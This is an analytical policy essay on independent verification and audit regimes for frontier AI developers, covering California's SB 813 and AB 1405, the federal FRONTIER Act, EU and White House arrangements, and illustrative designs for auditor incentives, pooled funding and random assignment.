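Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates AI auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as IVOs. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them.

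The law expressly says that an audit is not required to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. If someone sues a developer, an audit that meets the state's standards can serve as evidence, but it does not decide the case.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill originally made certification a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption of reasonable care, which the legislature also dropped. The final law therefore gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but it also makes a lenient report less valuable to them.

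A June 2026 version of the bill would have created two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that went well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A strict verifier could have competed for developers who wanted the higher grade. The final text has no such levels, so the agency would have to create another way for verifiers to benefit from being stricter than the minimum.

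An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the developer it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good report or hiding a bribe in an inflated fee.

A fixed fee does not remove the value of being hired again, which made auditors lenient in Acemoglu's model. An independent verification organization (IVO) can still lose years of work by writing a harsh report.

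If read broadly, the rule could even hinder mutual monitoring. In Kofman and Lawarrée's game, for example, the reward for exposing another auditor depends on the result. The rule seems to concern payments from the developer, so the state could probably offer such a reward. It would help if the agency made this clear when it writes the criteria.

IVOs must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, summarising their methods and describing any change in governance or funding that affects their independence. An IVO that earned 90% of its income from one developer when it was designated, and still does, would have no change to report. The agency could close this gap by asking applicants what share of their income comes from each client.

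The text does not cap the share of an IVO's fees that comes from one client, an IVO's market share, or stakes in competing IVOs. One IVO could verify every developer in the state, or one investor could own several IVOs. The criteria exclude "operational or management dependence" on the developer but do not mention financial dependence. The agency has to consider conflicts of interest, and it could treat a large fee share as one. It will also have to decide whether an evaluator that relies on free computing from a developer is operationally dependent on that developer.

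The agency may find it hard to discover a lenient IVO. It can consider misrepresentations in audit reports when it decides whether to remove an IVO, but the law does not require IVOs to send it those reports or anyone to repeat their tests. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so if the agency obtained a sample of audits, it could compare the work with those descriptions.

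### AB 1405 and the auditor's next job

The governor signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI company needs to comply with state law. A general test of a model's capabilities may not count as a covered audit.

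The law bars auditors from taking on a client if they have a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself such a tie. Auditors also may not evaluate controls that they designed or operated for the client. This could affect an evaluator in Apollo's position at OpenAI, if its work there counted as a covered audit.

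The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred an auditor from accepting a job with a client within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law bars the people doing an audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit.

The final rule is clearer about whom it covers, because it refers to each individual who conducts the audit. The earlier ban applied to the "AI auditor", which the bill defined as a person, partnership or corporation, so a firm's employees might have argued that it did not cover them. A long ban could also have deterred good auditors, just as it could deter good PCAOB inspectors.

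The state kept but narrowed a 12-month rule for moves in the other direction, from client to audit firm. An audit firm may not assign someone who worked for the client in the past year if that person was materially responsible for or materially involved in what the firm is auditing. A former employee from an unrelated department can join the audit immediately.

Licensed accountants do not have to follow these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. Complaints against them go to the state's accountancy board. Large accounting firms and specialist AI auditors could therefore compete for the same clients under different rules and regulators.

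Anyone, including a rival's employee, can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It first has to give the auditor a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest its removal. This is fair to an auditor that made an honest mistake, but a dishonest auditor could also correct its report and stay in the registry, which reduces the expected punishment.

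A competing auditor will rarely have the evidence to report another. The auditor gives its report to the client and keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years, but the law does not let a successor or competitor see those documents.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would create a compulsory market for IVOs. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, an earlier draft would have required all large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO that reported to a federal AI testing centre. The bill as introduced would apply that requirement to fewer developers.

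*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes two levels of checks. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it. "Very large" developers must also hire licensed IVOs to judge whether the plan would be adequate if followed. A developer is very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years.

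A very large developer could thus face an auditor checking whether it kept to its plan and an IVO judging whether the plan was good enough. If the auditor found full compliance and a serious accident followed, the IVO's approval of the plan would look doubtful. This would be useful monitoring only if the two bodies were independent of each other. They would also be checking different things, so either could miss a problem without the other noticing.

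The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. Fathom (2026) welcomed the government's power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work does not hold up in practice. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wanted the government to have more ways of making companies fix problems before that point. A strict verifier could be discouraged if its warnings had no effect until then.

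Revoking a licence would be difficult if there were only a few IVOs. Suppose three IVOs each serve two large developers. Closing one would leave two developers without a verifier. If the remaining IVOs took on one each, their workloads would grow by half. Scholl notes that governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms for similar reasons. The bill would require GAO, the audit office of Congress, to review the IVO market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. The review could show that the market was becoming too concentrated, but it wouldn't create a replacement for a failed IVO.

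King, a supporter of the bill at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI also supports the independent audits, though not the whole bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers compulsory government review and has said third-party audits alone are not enough. A government reviewer would have no fees to lose but would be more exposed to political pressure, as the American audit inspectors found in 2025.

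The table compares the three schemes in which a public body would register or license auditors.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | Only if another law requires it | Yes, above certain sizes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay | The developer may pay | Presumably the developer |
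| Who can remove an auditor from the market? | The state agency | The state agency, with a separate process for accountants | The federal government, for IVOs |
| Does a second auditor check the first one's work? | Not required | Not required | Possibly some overlap for very large developers |

### Illinois, Europe and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 makes yearly audits compulsory from 2028, so a developer unhappy with its auditor will no longer have the option, which SB 813 allows, of going without one. But if the developer still arranges and pays for the audit itself, it can look for a more lenient auditor, and could do so every year. French companies, by contrast, must appoint their auditors for six years.

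BillTrack50 reports that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new audit obligations on AI developers. If Congress passed the bill, it could affect the Illinois requirement. SB 813 seems less likely to be overridden because it imposes no duty on developers.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They find the evaluators themselves, and can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the market grow.

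The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts could find what the developer's chosen evaluator missed or left out. This is the closest of these arrangements to a back-check, although the Commission does not have to use the power regularly.

The companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditor or evaluator, and the accord does not specify who pays. The accord has no legal force, so no public body can use it to disqualify an auditor. A company that dismissed a critical evaluator and hired a more lenient one could still claim to be keeping its promise.

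### Sharing findings and antitrust law

Neither California law gives auditors a right to share findings with each other or protects them from antitrust claims if they do. The final version of AB 1405 drops an earlier restriction on disclosing confidential information, so an auditor's contract with its client will largely determine what the auditor may share. The law protects employees who report their own audit firm to the authorities, but appears to offer no similar protection to someone who reports a rival firm.

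Sharing technical findings is usually less risky under antitrust law than agreeing on business terms. Clients and the public can benefit when two auditors tell each other about a flaw in a common test, but if the auditors also agree on fees, they are fixing prices. An agreement to refuse any developer that does not let them publish freely is a less clear case. It could make audits more honest, but a developer could call it an illegal boycott. Auditors who are unsure what the law allows may decide not to talk to each other at all.

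California could not remove this risk simply by declaring such agreements legal. Under American law, a state can usually shield private firms from federal antitrust claims only if it clearly intends to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what the firms do. Congress could create an exemption more easily, and the FRONTIER Act would be a natural place for one. The White House accord and the European Code are voluntary, so neither can exempt anyone from competition law.

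Auditors could also share findings through a public body. Each would send its report to an official, who would remove information about fees and clients' business plans and pass the technical findings to the other auditors. SB 813 already requires working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency can also consult auditors. These groups could discuss common weaknesses in tests, but the law does not require anyone to bring them audit results.

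## Several auditors for a few AI developers: a worked design

California's SB 813 sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income one developer may provide. Auditors would find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. The calculations below are illustrative and do not come from any published proposal. They assume six developers, the number that signed the White House accord.

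### Six clients and a 15% ceiling

An auditor with no other income needs at least seven clients to stay within a 15% ceiling on the share of income from any one client, because six equal clients would each supply 16.7%. Income from other sources can reduce each client's share.

| Developers audited, all paying the same | Most that they may provide together | Income needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
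| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 90% | 10% |

*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, suggesting that frontier AI may need a higher threshold than the usual 10% or 15%, or that auditors could also serve other AI companies or do other kinds of work. The other work has to come from other clients, because consulting for the same six developers would deepen the auditors' dependence on them.

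One source might be the organisations that use AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want auditors to examine AI where people use it, for example in a tutoring program built on a frontier model. The company that sells the program would pay for some of this work, and might also hope for a good report on the underlying model.

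An auditor that works for all six developers can afford to lose any one of them, but not all of them. Suppose every developer would rather not have outsiders examine how it monitors the models it uses internally. An auditor that insisted on examining this would risk up to 90% of its income, and so would its rivals, which have the same six clients. A cap on fees limits the influence of any one developer, but it doesn't address preferences that all the developers share.

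### What silence is worth

Suppose a finding would delay a developer's next model, and hiding it is worth π = $300 million to the developer. In Kofman and Lawarrée's game, the client has to bribe every auditor, so the bribes to *n* auditors can average at most π/*n*. The reward for exposing the others has to exceed that amount, which is $150 million for two auditors and $60 million for five. The punishment for lying has to be at least as large.

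Only auditors who study the same question count towards *n*. OpenAI's four assessors, for example, each have a different task. If only one of them can find a particular fault, the developer needs to bribe only that one, and the reward has to exceed the full $300 million.

Evaluators could not pay such penalties. METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026, so a fine of $150 million would bankrupt it and a fine of $60 million nearly would. Somebody would also have to set aside money for the reward, even though nobody collects it if the scheme works. Adding auditors soon stops helping much. The tenth lowers the required reward only from about $33 million to $30 million.

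These sums apply to outright bribes, which are risky for both sides. The prospect of future work is more likely to tempt an auditor, and a much smaller reward can outweigh it. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit of moderate depth might cost $1 million or more. If a fifth of that is profit and the auditor hopes to audit the client every year for ten years, staying silent is worth $2 million to the auditor. If all six developers would drop an auditor that caused trouble for one of them, staying silent is worth $12 million.

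Even a small cash reward would conflict with the rules that evaluators want. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, which would tempt an auditor to exaggerate. A reward for proving that a colleague filed a false report is different, because it depends on evidence that others can check, but the letter makes no exception for it.

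Future assignments could partly replace the money. Suppose an exposed auditor had been doing eight audits a year at a profit of $200,000 each. If a public body gave that work to the rival that caught it, the rival would gain $1.6 million a year. That is enough to outweigh the loss of one client, but far too little to outweigh a $60 million bribe. Outright bribery calls for penalties on individuals, such as prison or a ban from the profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, which would make it clear whom to punish, and notes that a similar rule improved financial audits.

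### When honest auditors disagree

Suppose two honest auditors answer a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether it can help someone make a particular weapon. As in the earlier example, each auditor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Auditor 2 is right | Auditor 2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor 1 is right** | 64% | 16% |
| **Auditor 1 is wrong** | 16% | 4% |

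If a regulator investigates the 32% of questions on which the auditors disagree and fines whichever one is wrong $60 million, an honest auditor can expect to lose $9.6 million per question (16% of $60 million) and would not accept that risk for a fee of $1 million.

The auditors could avoid the fines by copying each other. They would then always agree, but readers would learn less from their agreement. When two independent auditors agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 cases out of 68), compared with 80% when one has copied the other.

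Paying auditors for accuracy has a similar flaw if serious faults are rare. If nine models in ten do not have the fault, an auditor who always reports "no fault" without testing is right 90% of the time, and looks better than the honest auditor who is right 80% of the time. A regulator can catch this auditor with planted faults. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are simulated. An auditor who finds 80% of faults has almost no chance of missing five planted ones in a row, while the auditor who tests nothing misses them all. Planting a fault in a model can be expensive and dangerous, so it may be better to plant it in the records that auditors read.

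Small, repeated penalties punish an honest mistake less harshly than a large penalty does. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a scheme for checking add-on skills for AI agents, in which a random panel of auditors votes on each skill and those on the losing side forfeit part of their deposits. A simulation ran for 600 rounds, with panels of five drawn from 20 auditors, five of whom were malicious. Fully honest auditors' deposits grew from 100 to 189, and those of auditors who were right 80% of the time grew to 148, while the malicious auditors lost their deposits and reputations.

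That scheme relies on an honest majority and many rounds. Six developers, each audited once a year, would take a century to produce 600 audits. The scheme also penalises an auditor who notices something the rest of the panel missed, though catching such things is the main reason to have several auditors.

### What reruns and shared records can fix

Some disagreement between auditors is due to chance, and repeating the tests reduces it. If an auditor's 20% error rate comes entirely from chance differences between test runs, taking the majority result of nine runs cuts it to 2%. Two such auditors then disagree only 4% of the time. Repeating the tests does not reduce error that comes from a poor method.

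Shared records help when auditors have seen different evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. They sometimes disagreed because a project's documents described a security scan without showing that it was compulsory. Logs of when the scan ran would resolve many of these disagreements.

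Auditors can also read the same evidence and judge it differently. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI models checked 300 solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. Two flagged about 26% of the solutions and the third flagged 46%. A steady difference in strictness like this is fairly easy to handle. All auditors could grade a common sample once a year, so that readers know who is strict. But publishing the results would be unwise while developers still choose their own auditors, because developers could use them to pick a lenient one.

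Disagreement about principles is harder to correct. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that three experts agreed poorly when they rated an AI's responses on mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and their disagreement was systematic because they followed different clinical approaches. A penalty for disagreement would have pushed them towards one approach without showing that it was the safest.

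High agreement can be misleading too. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026), two people labelled whether attempts to get harmful answers from AI models had succeeded. For GPT-4o they agreed 97% of the time, but their agreement scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When nearly every case has the same answer, two careless labellers will agree on nearly everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes agreement between auditors as one measure of audit quality, which is reasonable if neither auditor can see the other's answer and the cases include enough faults to find.

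### Pooling the money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the auditors, much as Gujarat's experiment paid pollution auditors from a pool. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six developers would then provide $60 million to $300 million a year, enough for at least 60 audits at $1 million each if the fund had no other costs.

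Auditors would no longer depend on fees from any one developer, but they would depend on the fund for most of their income, so it matters a great deal who controls it. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would ask the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, to start it. Contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked an auditor's report could stop paying. If there were six equal contributors, losing one would cut the budget by a sixth.

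Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory by law and keep developers and auditors out of the fund's management. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

In this design, auditors bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run, and an independent committee oversees the choice. A developer may object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement. The fund pays certified auditors for following the approved plan, whatever they conclude, so an honest auditor loses no pay by disagreeing with another. If the developer withholds information, the auditor can report that the evidence was insufficient, and the developer does not pass the audit.

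An auditor can follow the plan even if the plan is bad, so Kalkar and colleagues want a separate oversight body to review samples of each auditor's work, and they want the fund to consider the results when it assigns new jobs. Their design also sets aside money for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original auditor could block. Most of the bodies the design requires do not yet exist for AI.

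### Where the second auditor comes in

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, with stricter rules on independence at the higher levels.

| Level | Who audits | Rules on money | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One organisation or a small team | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | An accredited lead auditor, perhaps with specialists | Income from a range of clients, cooling-off periods | About $1 million or more |
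| 3, high | Several accredited auditors over several years | Someone other than the developer pays | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies | At least as strict as level 3 | Several million a year |

The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers now and the second for the most advanced ones soon. When it came out in January 2026, it described the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. The first two levels, which developers could reach soonest, require neither a second auditor nor an independent payer, so a developer could follow the recommendation with one auditor that it chose and paid.

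This order makes sense if the main obstacle is technical, since a second auditor cannot do much without good access. But new funding could start before the technology is ready, because a fund could pay for a modest three-week test as well as a deep audit. The paper calls for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026, though it does not choose between funds, insurers, levies and payments from businesses that use AI.

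At the third level, the paper assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. This is a weaker assumption than the honest and competent majority a voting scheme needs, but the honest auditor helps only if it can report separately.

### Public auditors

A government auditor needs no fees from developers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine high-risk fields in the United States. Public bodies do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive or checking a company's claims is expensive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

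Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under government supervision, private auditors could examine companies' management and security and run tests that need only the model's answers. A public body could also appoint private auditors from a pool according to their expertise. The study describes how these fields divide the work but does not measure whether the audits succeed, so it offers little evidence that the same division would make AI safer.

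A public auditor is probably most useful when paired with a private one. The public auditor depends on politicians for its budget, while the private one depends on a fund or on clients, so the same threat is unlikely to silence both. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that test frontier models probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them in January 2026. If a government hired quickly, many of its recruits would come from the private auditors meant to work alongside the public one.

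### Drawing auditors at random

Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it does less to stop auditors from protecting each other. In the earlier example of auditors who meet repeatedly, a silent agreement broke only when the pool had at least eleven auditors, even with a reward equal to everything the client had to hide. If eleven auditors shared two audits a year at each of six developers, each would get about one audit a year and would need other work to stay in business.

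The real pool is even smaller for any one subject. An expert in biological weapons can't easily replace an expert in deception, so a pool of 12 auditors spread evenly over four subjects offers only three for each. Conflicts of interest can rule out some of those. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that an organisation should not help a developer and later audit it. If one of the three experts in a subject has advised the developer, only two remain, and a random draw of two will always select both.

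Koivula and Tlaie also want auditors to move to a different developer after a set period. This gives an auditor less reason to please its current client, but its successor has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. With two auditors for each subject, the fund could replace one at a time, and the one who stays could teach the newcomer those systems. The one who stays would also have the best chance to persuade the newcomer to overlook old mistakes. The newcomer would be harder to persuade if it filed its own conclusions before seeing the other auditor's.

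### What each extra auditor costs

Suppose a fund examines four subjects at each of the six developers every year. Each audit costs $1 million and takes six people four months, the same team size and length as Apollo's project at OpenAI that Mowshowitz described. Suppose also that each audit has a 1% chance of leaking the developer's secrets and a 20% chance of finishing late.

| | One auditor per subject | Two | Five |
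|---|---|---|---|
| Reward needed to prevent a bribe worth $300 million to the developer | Over $300 million | Over $150 million | Over $60 million |
| Audits a year | 24 | 48 | 120 |
| Fees | $24 million | $48 million | $120 million |
| Years of staff time | 48 | 96 | 240 |
| Chance of a leak at a given developer | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance that at least one report on a given subject is late | 20% | 36% | 67% |

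At the low end, Koivula and Tlaie's fund would raise $60 million. That would pay for two auditors per subject and leave $12 million for repeated tests and administration. Five auditors per subject would cost twice the $60 million and could occupy most of the specialists available at the start of 2026. A cheaper compromise would use two auditors for the most dangerous subjects and one for the rest, with a public institute repeating a fifth of the single auditor's tests.

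Leaks could be the largest cost. If stolen secrets would cost a developer $1 billion, a 1% chance of a leak per audit adds an expected cost of $10 million, ten times the fee. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists security risks, expense and damage to reputation among the drawbacks of outside reviews, and argues that practices from other industries can reduce them. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and computers, for instance, with only some of each team allowed to see the most sensitive material. Such limits also make it easier for the developer to control what auditors see. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a secure computing system that protects both sides' information, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

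Time may be the scarcest resource. Mother Jones reported that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total after two further visits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. A test of 20 business days takes roughly half of that, and repeating it after a disagreement takes the rest. Developers are unlikely to hold back every model until its auditors agree. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to let evaluators explain publicly how their conclusions differ, so that people using the model in the meantime at least know the question is open.
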